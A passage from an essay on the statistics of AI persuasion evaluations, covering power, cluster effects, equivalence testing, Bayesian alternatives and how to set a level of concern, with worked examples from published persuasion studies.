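| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 226 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 278 |
| 3 | 333 | 999 | 41 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 9,999 | 43 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of persuaders divided by the ICC, or 43 for three persuaders. Once each persuader has had many conversations, adding more only makes the estimates for those three people more precise.

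Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, turn this into a quick check. Researchers multiply the sample each group would need without clustering by the ICC, and the study is feasible only if each group has more clusters than the result. Their example, a trial of support workers for new mothers with 20 midwifery teams per group, aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 percent. Without clustering, it would have needed 385 women per group. With an ICC of 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough, but with an ICC of 0.07 the trial would need at least 27 teams per group, so no number of women in 20 teams could give it 80 percent power. Even a small ICC can be a problem when there are very few clusters. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per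 group cannot reach 80 percent power for a *d* of 0.25 if the ICC is above 0.019.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence I know of on how much human persuaders really differ. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Within each type of human persuader, such as debaters or ordinary survey participants, the standard deviation of individuals' persuasive effects was only about 0.7 points. The intervals in the paper suggest that final ratings had a standard deviation of something like 18 points after adjusting for the starting rating, which would make the ICC about 0.0015. The 19 professional canvassers in the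 study held about 51 conversations each, so their design effect would be only about 1.08.

The small differences between individual persuaders are reassuring, but types of persuader differed much more. Compared with the control group, ordinary participants moved people by 4.7 points and coached debaters by 9.7. The result of comparing AI with humans therefore depends heavily on which kind of human the researchers recruit.

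Topics usually work differently, because most studies use the same topics in both groups. If people already like one of the policies, that raises the ratings in both groups and cancels out. What doesn't cancel out is that the model may be more persuasive on some topics than on others. If τ is the standard deviation of its effect across topics and the study uses *T* topics, the standard error of the average effect is approximately:

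$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Adding participants reduces only the second term. In the 2026 study, AI's advantage over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points, including some sampling noise. Suppose another study draws three topics at random, the true average effect is 5 points, and τ is 2. Even with unlimited participants, the 95 percent interval would typically extend about 5 points either side of the estimate, partly because three topics are too few to estimate precisely how much the effect varies between them. The study would have only about a 62 percent chance of detecting the effect. With ten topics, the interval would extend about 1.4 points either side, and the study would almost certainly detect the effect.

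Written messages are also a sample. If 500 people read the same essay, the researchers learn a lot about that essay but little about how persuasive its author is in general. Anthropic's 2024 study handled this well by collecting ratings of 168 different human-written arguments.

Researchers can avoid treating topics as a sample by limiting their conclusion to the topics they tested. Hackenburg and colleagues in effect did this by treating the ten policies as a fixed list in their statistical model. Their intervals therefore describe the average advantage on those ten policies, which the elite debaters chose because they expected to argue them best. A developer that wants to rule out dangerous persuasion in general can't limit its conclusion this way.

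### What a study with 100 people per group would have missed

The largest experiments on AI persuasion show how many real effects are too small for a modest study to detect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade and randomly varied the prompt, the extra training and whether the model had personal information about the participant. People rated their agreement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent dropped out after assignment, and the main results held when the researchers assumed those people had not changed their minds.

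The 2026 study was smaller, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, but unlike the 2025 study, it also tested human persuaders. They included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The most persuasive could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as they could instead of setting the sample size with a power calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, which would give a minimum detectable effect of roughly 2.3 points between two groups of that size.

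The table gives some of the results in points on the 0–100 scale, with 95 percent intervals where the papers report them. The last two columns are my estimates. They assume that the new study also adjusts for starting opinions, which leaves a standard deviation of 18 points, and that each person has one conversation.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Chance that 100 people per group would detect it | People per group for 80% power |
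|---|---|---|---|
| **2026 study** | | | |
| AI vs ordinary participants | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 90% | 75 |
| AI vs professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 64% | 145 |
| AI vs tournament winners | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 60% | 160 |
| AI vs elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 44% | 240 |
| AI vs coached elite debaters | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 36% | 300 |
| **2025 study** | | | |
| March 2025 GPT-4o vs August 2024 GPT-4o | 3.5 (p < 0.001) | 28% | 415 |
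| Prompt to use facts and evidence vs basic prompt | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) | 15% | 970 |
| Model trained with ten times the computation | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 10% | 2,000 |
| Personal information vs none | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | 5% | 27,500 |

The estimates are sensitive to the standard deviation. If it were 22 points, the numbers in the last column would be about 50 percent larger, and if it were 15, they would be about 30 percent smaller.

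A study with 100 people per group would almost certainly have detected that AI is persuasive, since the average effect in the 2026 study was about 14 points compared with the control group. But it would probably have missed AI's advantage over elite debaters, and the researchers might have reported that AI was "on par" with them. A study with 100 people in total would probably also have missed the advantage over canvassers and tournament winners.

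The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o worries me most, because developers make similar comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. The newer version moved people by 11.8 points and the older one by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the researchers estimated the gap at 3.5 points, an increase in persuasiveness of about 40 percent. Seven in ten studies with 100 people per group would have found no significant difference.

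A small study can also exaggerate the effects it detects. With 100 people per group and this much variation, a result is significant only if the estimate is at least 5 points. Any significant estimate of the 2.3-point gain from a better prompt would be more than twice the true value.

Large studies can also miss effects. In the 2025 paper, the researchers trained a second model to choose whichever of several candidate replies looked most persuasive. In the second experiment, which had 27,605 participants across all its conditions, this made no detectable difference for the leading companies' models (−0.08 points, p = 0.86). In the third, it increased their persuasion by 0.80 points (p < 0.001). Anyone who had stopped after the second experiment could easily have concluded that the method did not work on these models. The true effects may also have differed, because the experiments used different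 models and different numbers of candidate replies.

The 2026 paper contains two nonsignificant results that support different conclusions. Coaching raised the debaters' persuasiveness by an estimated 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to +2.5), so it may have done nothing or may have helped noticeably. Coached debaters and AI models restricted to human message length and writing speed differed by an estimated 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6). This is fairly good evidence that the two were similarly persuasive on these policies, because the interval excludes a difference as large as the 4.1-point advantage of unrestricted AI.

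### Donations and delayed effects

In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or a control model that discussed something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the AI model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these two estimates. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is well established, but the ratio is much less certain. If the difference stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to about 11, depending on where the canvassers' true effect fell within its interval.

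Donations varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of roughly 41 pence, judging by the intervals. A study with 100 people per group would have had about a 96 percent chance of detecting the AI model's effect and a 72 percent chance of detecting its advantage over the canvassers. It would have had only a 21 percent chance of detecting the canvassers' own effect, so the researchers might well have concluded that professional fundraisers don't work.

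The researchers also report that, among people who donated, those who had talked to the AI model gave 12.9 points more of their bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser. This comparison uses only part of the sample. Random assignment also no longer guarantees that it is fair, because the AI model persuaded more people to donate, so the two groups of donors may have included different kinds of people.

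Lasting effects are harder to measure than immediate ones. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them (about 69 percent) rated the policies again. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

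Detecting a lasting effect of 1.9 points with 80 percent power would take at least 1,400 people per group at the follow-up, which means starting with about 2,000 per group if 31 percent drop out. The number needed is probably higher, because opinions measured months apart are less strongly correlated, so adjusting for the starting rating removes less noise.

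## How does an equivalence test rule out an effect?

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model's effect is large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect. If the data would be surprising given an effect that large, the evaluator rejects the assumption and concludes that the effect is too small to matter.

The method comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic medicine has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original, and a trial too small to find a difference doesn't show that. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out what became the standard test. Experts in medicine, not statisticians, first decide how large a difference would matter.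 The trial then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large.

With this reversal, the 5 percent error rate limits how often researchers wrongly clear a model, whereas in an ordinary test it limits how often they declare an effect that does not exist. If a model's true effect is exactly at the level of concern, researchers will wrongly clear it 5 percent of the time, and less often if the effect is larger. A small, noisy study no longer helps a developer who hopes to find nothing, because it will usually fail to reject the hypothesis that the model is a concern. That failure doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, and researchers might still clear it with a larger study.

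### Two one-sided tests, step by step

The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The two invented studies from earlier, which both had a p-value of 0.48, show how it works. The larger one had 10,000 people per group, and the model group was ahead by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.707. Suppose a gap of 2 points in either direction would concern the evaluators.

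1. Before collecting data, they set equivalence bounds at −2 and +2 points.
2. They test whether the gap could be +2 or more. The estimate is 1.5 points below that bound, or 2.12 standard errors. If the true gap were 2 points, only 1.7 percent of studies would produce an estimate this low, so the p-value is 0.017.
3. They test whether the gap could be −2 or less. The estimate is 2.5 points above that bound, or 3.54 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.0002.
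4. They compare the larger p-value with 0.05. Since 0.017 is below the cutoff, they reject both possibilities and conclude that the gap is between −2 and +2 points.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must succeed and the true gap cannot be beyond both bounds at once. The chance of wrongly concluding that the gap is within the bounds therefore stays at or below 5 percent.

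To pass both tests, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each bound. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate and leaves 5 percent on each side, to lie entirely between the bounds. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), a PNAS guide to equivalence testing, describes the test and the interval as one decision expressed in two ways. For the larger study, the interval runs from −0.7 to +1.7 points. For the study with 100 people per group, it runs from −6.6 to +16.6, so the evaluators could not rule out a 10-point effect. Even if the two groups had scored exactly the same, a study that small could not have ruled out an 11-point effect.

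Before TOST became standard, many drug researchers declared two products equivalent if the difference was nonsignificant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a difference that mattered. Schuirmann showed that this rule can penalise precision, the same problem that Hoenig and Heisey described. In one example, a small trial has equivalence bounds of −20 and +20 units. Under the old rule, an observed difference of 10 units counted as equivalence with a standard error of 6 but not with a standard error of 2, because the difference was then significant. TOST declares equivalence only in the second case. The old rule could also declare products equivalent in up to 20 percent of large trials in which the true difference was exactly at the bound.

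### When only the upper bound matters

A generic drug can deliver too much or too little, so regulators need both bounds. A developer ruling out dangerous persuasion usually worries only about an increase, since a new model that is less persuasive than its predecessor is no cause for concern. That developer needs only step 2, the upper-bound test. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, that researchers can drop the lower bound. Medical researchers test only the lower bound, in a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

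The lower bound still matters if the claim is that two persuaders are about equal. It also matters if a model might push people away from the view it argues for, because a manipulator could then have it argue against the view they want people to adopt.

The sample size calculation resembles the one for detecting an effect. To pass the test, the estimate has to be 1.645 standard errors below the bound. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors lower. If Δ is the bound and δ is the true effect, both in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

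$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 0.84)^2}{(\Delta - \delta)^2} \approx \frac{12.4}{(\Delta - \delta)^2}$$

A bound of 0.1 requires about 1,240 people per group if the model has no effect. If the true effect is half the bound, the gap between the effect and the bound is half as wide, and the study needs four times as many people. The table compares these sample sizes with those needed to detect an effect, all at 80 percent power.

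| Effect in standard deviations | People per group to detect it | To rule it out with an upper-bound test, if the true effect is zero | To rule it out with an upper-bound test, if the true effect is half as large | To rule it out in both directions with TOST, if the true effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 310 | 1,240 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,240 | 4,960 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,960 | 19,840 | 6,850 |

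TOST needs more participants than the upper-bound test because both of its one-sided tests must succeed, so each needs about a 90 percent chance of success.

Ruling out an effect may take fewer participants than detecting it, but only if the true effect is zero. In the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens warns researchers not to assume zero when they have good reason to expect a small effect. Persuasion researchers often have such a reason. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a 3.5-point gain in persuasion between two generations of a model, the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o. If ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points, the developer needs about 330 people per group if the new model is no more persuasive than the old one, but nearly 1,800 if it is truly 2 points more persuasive. If the true gain is exactly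 3.5 points, the model will pass only 5 percent of the time, however large the study is.

Power also means something different in an equivalence test, namely the probability that a model with an acceptable effect passes. Low power makes such a model more likely to fail, which gives its developer a reason to pay for a larger study. Safety depends more on the 5 percent cutoff, which sets the chance of false reassurance. An evaluator who finds that chance too high could lower the cutoff to 1 percent, which would raise the 12.4 in the formula to about 20.

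A developer who measures several outcomes has to decide in advance how to combine them. If the claim requires the model to be below the bound on every outcome, each test can use the 5 percent cutoff without a correction, for the same reason TOST can. But if one passing result is enough, false reassurance becomes much more likely. With five independent outcomes whose true effects are all exactly at the bound, at least one would pass 23 percent of the time.

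The same logic applies to social games, although counts of wins need a different calculation.

### Four possible results

A study can test both whether an effect differs from zero and whether it is smaller than the bound. The two results can combine in four ways, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues include all four if we use an illustrative bound of 2 points on the 0–100 scale. The 90% intervals below follow from the 95% intervals in their papers.

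| Comparison | Difference in points (90% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Difference of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI limited to human message length and speed vs coached debaters | 0.0 (−1.4 to 1.3) | No | Yes |
| AI with personal information vs without | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes | Yes |
| AI told to use facts and evidence vs basic prompt | 2.3 (1.9 to 2.7) | Yes | No |
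| Debaters with coaching vs without | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) | No | No |

With this bound, the comparison with coached debaters supports the claim that the two persuaders were about equally persuasive on the policies tested, but the evidence on the effect of coaching is inconclusive.

The effect of personal information is real but below the bound, and a developer could reasonably report both facts. An ordinary test with many participants will often detect effects this small. Tomek and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where two groups have significantly different heart rates but researchers can still rule out a difference of 3 beats per minute.

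The result for the facts-and-evidence prompt is significant, but the true effect could be slightly above or below 2 points. AI's 8.2-point advantage over ordinary participants, by contrast, was clearly above the bound. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend three-sided testing, which separates these cases by testing whether an effect is below, within or above the range between the bounds. This matters for safety because a developer may want to respond differently to proof that a model exceeds the level of concern than to an inconclusive result.

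Passing an equivalence test doesn't justify saying there is "no effect", since effects smaller than the bounds remain possible. Lakens's chapter also advises against vague words such as "similar" and "comparable", and recommends always stating the bounds. For example, a developer might write that it had ruled out an increase of 2 points or more, using a test that would wrongly rule out such an increase at most 5 percent of the time.

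### Are language models as persuasive as people on average?

Few published studies of AI persuasion include an equivalence test, but readers can often do one using the confidence interval. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Two of the estimates came from the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues.

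Hölbling and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference in persuasiveness between the model and the humans, measured in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means the model was more persuasive. The average was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and a p-value of .530. They describe this as insufficient evidence of an overall difference, but also write that language models "can match human performance".

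With a bound of 0.1, the data support a stronger statement about the average. The 95% interval is 0.141 wide, so the standard error is 0.036. The unrounded estimate is about 0.0225, or 2.15 standard errors below the bound, which gives a p-value of about 0.016 for the upper-bound test. The 90% interval runs from −0.037 to 0.082, so it is also above the lower bound of −0.1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the average difference between models and humans in these studies was less than 2.5 points in either direction. The equivalence test would have failed with a bound of 0.05.

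The results behind the average vary a lot. The studies covered politics, health, propaganda and quizzes, and participants read a single message in some and had a conversation in others. The outcomes included whether people complied, whether they supported a policy and how effective they thought a message was. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76 percent, which means that about three quarters of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling noise.

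A prediction interval shows what this heterogeneity implies for a new setting. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, while the prediction interval describes where the true effect in another study of this general kind is likely to fall. It depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. The paper doesn't report τ, but the I² and the sample sizes imply a value of about 0.10. The 95% prediction interval is then:

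$$0.0225 \pm 2.23\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.036^2} \approx -0.21 \text{ to } 0.26$$

The multiplier is 2.23 instead of 1.96 because 12 estimates are too few to measure the variation precisely. The upper end of the interval is more than two and a half times the bound that the average passed. On the scale with a standard deviation of 25, the model in a new study could truly be anywhere from 5 points less persuasive than the humans to 6 points more persuasive. The model's true advantage in a new setting has about a one in four chance of exceeding 0.1. These figures are approximate, partly because τ is uncertain, but a developer clearly could not use the average to rule out an advantage of 0.1 in an untested setting.

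Adding participants to the same kinds of studies wouldn't solve this problem. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, with a τ of 0.10 the range containing the true effects in 95 percent of settings would still extend about 0.2 on either side of it. To make a narrower prediction, they would have to learn which features of a setting make models more persuasive.

Hölbling and colleagues looked for such features but had too little data to identify them reliably. When they considered format alone, the difference between single messages and conversations was nonsignificant (p = .525), but the 95% interval includes a 0.2 advantage for conversations. When they also accounted for topic and model, conversations were significantly more persuasive, by 0.49. They warn that this analysis may overfit, since it estimates five differences from only 12 results. If the effect is real, the overall average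 understates how persuasive models are in the conversations that manipulation evaluations usually test.

A comparison with human persuaders cannot rule out persuasion, because a model that matched humans in every setting could still persuade people. The average may also be out of date, since it includes none of the newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Reporting the tightest bound

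Besides reporting whether a result passes a particular bound, researchers can report the smallest bound it would have passed. For an upper-bound test, this is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which comes to 0.082 for the meta-analysis and to 1.7 and 16.6 points for the two invented studies. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) describes the corresponding figure for TOST as the smallest effect size that researchers can "rule out".

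*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) took this approach to studying introspection in language models. It altered the models' internal activity while they processed a question, then asked them whether anything had changed. In control trials, it altered nothing. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial receives a higher detection score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, and the tightest bound was 0.15 percentage points from chance.

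Ferrara reported the tightest bound because, with so many trials, an effect far too small to matter could be statistically significant in an ordinary test, and because the result then did not depend on a bound the researcher had picked.

Ferrara also checked that the method could detect the ability if it existed, by training a version of one model to report these changes. In a final test, that version correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones. A persuasion study could run a similar check by including a persuader who is known to be effective. If that persuader also appeared to have no effect, a narrow interval around zero for the model would be weak evidence that the model cannot persuade, because the study may be unable to detect persuasion.

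The bound applies only to the measured outcome. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so its score was exactly 0.5. Yet its confidence was lower when its activity had been altered, and this difference separated altered from unaltered trials with a score of 0.647. A persuasion study could likewise put a tight bound on the effect on petition signatures but miss a change in beliefs.

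Reporting the tightest bound would be especially useful when a company keeps its threshold secret. Gemini 3 Pro's odds ratio was 3.6, so on the same rough assumptions as before, Google DeepMind could have reported that it had ruled out odds ratios above about 5. Readers could then have compared that bound with the odds ratio that would concern them, without the company disclosing its alert threshold.

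Some statisticians would replace fixed bounds entirely. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a particular bound objectively, and that a bound calculated from the data is more useful than a pass-or-fail result. That seems right for a scientific report, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still has to judge whether the bound is low enough. If it sets that standard after seeing the result, the standard provides little protection.

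### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, which represents beliefs about the effect before the study. This produces a posterior, which gives a probability for each possible effect size. Evaluators can specify a region of practical equivalence, which plays the same role as the equivalence bounds, and check whether the most credible values all lie inside it. They can also state the probability that the effect exceeds the bound, which a p-value does not provide.

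If the prior treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, a Bayesian analysis usually gives probabilities close to the p-values from TOST. With such a prior, the meta-analysis gives a 1.6 percent probability that the average advantage exceeds 0.1. The invented study with 100 people per group gives a 24 percent probability that the model's effect exceeds 10 points.

According to Lakens's chapter, the main advantage of this approach is that it can use prior information, particularly when data are scarce. In a safety evaluation, this is also the main risk. Suppose a developer analyses the study with 100 people per group using a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability of an effect above 10 points is then 0.04 percent instead of 24 percent. But it was already 0.04 percent under the prior alone, so the study contributed almost nothing to the reassuring conclusion.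 Reporting results for several priors, including a pessimistic one, would make this obvious.

A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The meta-analysis result is about eight times as likely if the average difference is zero as if it is 0.1. Researchers more often compare zero with a range of possible effects, and the Bayes factor then depends on that range. If the alternative is a normal distribution of effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is only 2.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it rises to 11, because a hypothesis that allows for very large effects gives less probability to an estimate near zero.

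A developer could get a Bayes factor that more strongly favours "no effect" by comparing it with an implausibly large effect. A Bayes factor that favours zero does not show that the effect is below the level of concern unless the alternative consists of effects above that level. Lakens (2017) suggests reporting Bayesian and ordinary tests together, since researchers use them to answer different questions.

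### Is the bound arbitrary?

The most common objection to equivalence testing is that the conclusion can depend on which bounds the researcher chooses. For example, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of experiments on how people judge legal cases, tested two nonsignificant results against bounds of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. One passed easily, with a p-value of .003, and the other narrowly failed, with a p-value of .051. Both would have passed with bounds of 0.25, and neither would have passed with bounds of 0.1.

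Tomek and colleagues reply that scientific conclusions always depend on context, and that stating and justifying a bound lets others scrutinize the judgement. A developer who sets no bound and treats a nonsignificant result as reassuring is implicitly accepting any effects the study was too small to detect. With 100 people per group, these effects include a 10-point increase, even if nobody would defend that as safe.

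A developer who chooses the bound after seeing the results creates a more serious problem. Any study can pass if the developer sets the bound just above the upper end of the study's interval, and the 5 percent limit on false reassurance then no longer holds. Fitzgerald calls this "ROPE-hacking", after the region of practical equivalence, and cites evidence of it in medical research. Registering the bound in advance only partly solves the problem, because researchers can register one that is far too high. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or affected people for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and using the median answer.

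A bound based on convenience can have the same flaw even when the researchers act in good faith. Lakens (2017) suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for a bound use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, this gives a TOST bound of about 0.41 standard deviations, or 10 points if the standard deviation is 25. This approach may be acceptable in basic research, where others can run a larger study if they care about smaller effects. In a safety evaluation, it would give the smallest studies the most lenient standard. The bound should instead depend on the harm an effect could cause, which is hard to determine.

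In some cases the conclusion is the same for any reasonable bound. Fitzgerald was able to reproduce the estimates behind 135 claims that one thing had little or no effect on another, from 81 articles published in leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. Fitzgerald ran TOST on these estimates with two sets of bounds, 0.2 standard deviations in either direction and a partial correlation of 0.1. More than a quarter of published estimates in economics are smaller than the second bound. Even with these lenient bounds, between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates behind the average claim failed the test, depending on the bound and the method of averaging.

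Fitzgerald also asked 62 researchers what failure rate they would accept. The median answer was 11 to 13 percent, depending on the bound, and they correctly expected the actual rate to be much higher. To reduce the failure rate for correlations to 13 percent, economists would have to treat a correlation of 0.32 as negligible, even though it is larger than nearly three quarters of the effects they publish. Fitzgerald's criticism of these claims therefore doesn't depend on a controversial choice of bound.

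Many of these effects may be small even though the claims failed the test, because imprecision explained more of the failures than large estimates did. The test was also more lenient than a persuasion evaluation might need. On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a bound of 0.2 is 5 points, wide enough for the 3.5-point increase between the two versions of GPT-4o to pass.

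## How small must a persuasive effect be before it stops being a concern?

The smallest effect size of concern is the smallest effect that would change a safety decision, such as whether to release a model without extra safeguards. Researchers have to choose this number themselves, because an equivalence test takes it as an input. Psychologists often fall back on a convention that calls 0.2 standard deviations a small effect, but that convention is based on how an effect compares with others in psychology, not on the harm it could do.

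For a yes/no outcome near 50 percent, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a bound of 0.2 standard deviations is 10 points, and a model that persuaded fewer than one extra person in ten would fall within it. Much smaller effects can matter in politics. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) studied how much American campaign ads differ in persuasiveness. In 2018 the ads' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the article's figure of 1.5), which is about 0.03 standard deviations of vote choice. In the paper's simulations, choosing an above-average ad over a below-average one could still easily decide a close election. But a bound of 0.2 might be needlessly strict for a model that steers people between two harmless brands of vitamin.

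### Counting the people affected

If a model persuades one extra person in 100 and holds 10 million persuasive conversations, it changes 100,000 minds. A developer can set a bound on the effect by choosing a limit on the number of people persuaded and dividing it by the expected number of conversations. If the limit were 10,000 people, the bound would be 0.1 percentage points.

This ties the bound to harm, but it assumes that an effect measured in a study carries over in full to ordinary life, which is not true of advertising. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of an ad's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. Hewitt and colleagues estimated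 about 1 percent for ads in 2020 races below the presidency.

If only 14 percent of the effect carries over, the bound in the study can rise from 0.1 to 0.7 points. If 1 percent does, it can rise to 10 points. The same limit of 10,000 people can therefore lead to bounds that differ a hundredfold. The loss is probably smaller for chatbots than for ads, because someone who chooses to argue with a chatbot is at least paying attention, but Chen and colleagues had no measurement of the loss and assumed it was zero.

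The number of conversations is also hard to predict, and it depends on the deployment as well as the model. A bound that suits a trial with 10,000 users would be far too lax for a product with 100 million. Google DeepMind may consider the scope of a deployment when judging whether a dangerous model's safeguards are adequate, but its manipulation threshold describes what the model can do. A developer setting a bound for that threshold would have to assume the widest use it can foresee.

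### What campaigns already achieve

Another approach is to compare the model with persuasion that society already tolerates. Political campaigns are the best-studied case. The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed contains 146 experiments in which 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. It includes every experiment the campaigns ran on one testing platform, so nobody could leave out the disappointing ones. The average ad's immediate effect on vote choice was 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 it was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race.

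Effects in real elections look very different. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising.

| Campaign contact | Average effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| General elections, within two months of election day | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) |
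| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) |

Kalla and Broockman describe the first result as substantively zero. Their best guess is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. The interval excludes average effects above 0.55 percentage points, but an effect of that size would still add 5,500 votes per million people contacted. They argue that party labels leave campaigns little room to change minds shortly before a general election. Campaigns do persuade people on ballot measures, which carry no party label.

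A developer could therefore find an existing effect to support almost any bound between zero and 5 points. Comparing a model's effect with an existing one is fair only if the outcome, timing and setting match. A model that shifts opinion by 2 points in a survey is not necessarily more persuasive than campaigns that shift votes by 0.13 points in the field, because most of those 2 points might disappear outside the survey.

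The simplest solution is to show some participants a real campaign ad in the same study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this with seven leading models and two political issues, and found that the models shifted attitudes more than the ads did. A developer that had promised to keep its model less persuasive than an ordinary ad would probably have to report that the model had failed. The models were also considerably more persuasive when they argued for a policy than when they argued against it, so a test in only one direction could miss the larger effect.

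A model that is only as persuasive as a campaign ad could still be harmful. Viewers can usually recognise a campaign ad. Journalists and opponents can also answer it, but they cannot answer what a model says in a private conversation.

### The cost of persuading one person

Someone who wants to influence an election cares about the cost of each extra vote. A chatbot that wins votes for less money than existing methods gives that person a new capability, even if each conversation has only a modest effect.

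Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter from an experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. The cheapest was the survey platform Prolific, at $2.39 per conversation, and the most expensive was recruiting unpaid participants through ads on Meta's platforms, at $3.68. Dividing these costs by the 5-point lasting effect gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

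For video ads, Chen and colleagues used a cost of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each, and assumed that only 1 percent of the 5-point effect would survive outside the survey, which gives $100 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's advantage depends heavily on this assumption, because they counted 100 percent of the chatbot's effect. With the experts' median of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot.

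A developer could set the bound at the effect that would make the model exactly as cost-effective as existing methods:

$$\text{bound} = \frac{\text{cost of one conversation}}{\text{cost of persuading one person by existing means}}$$

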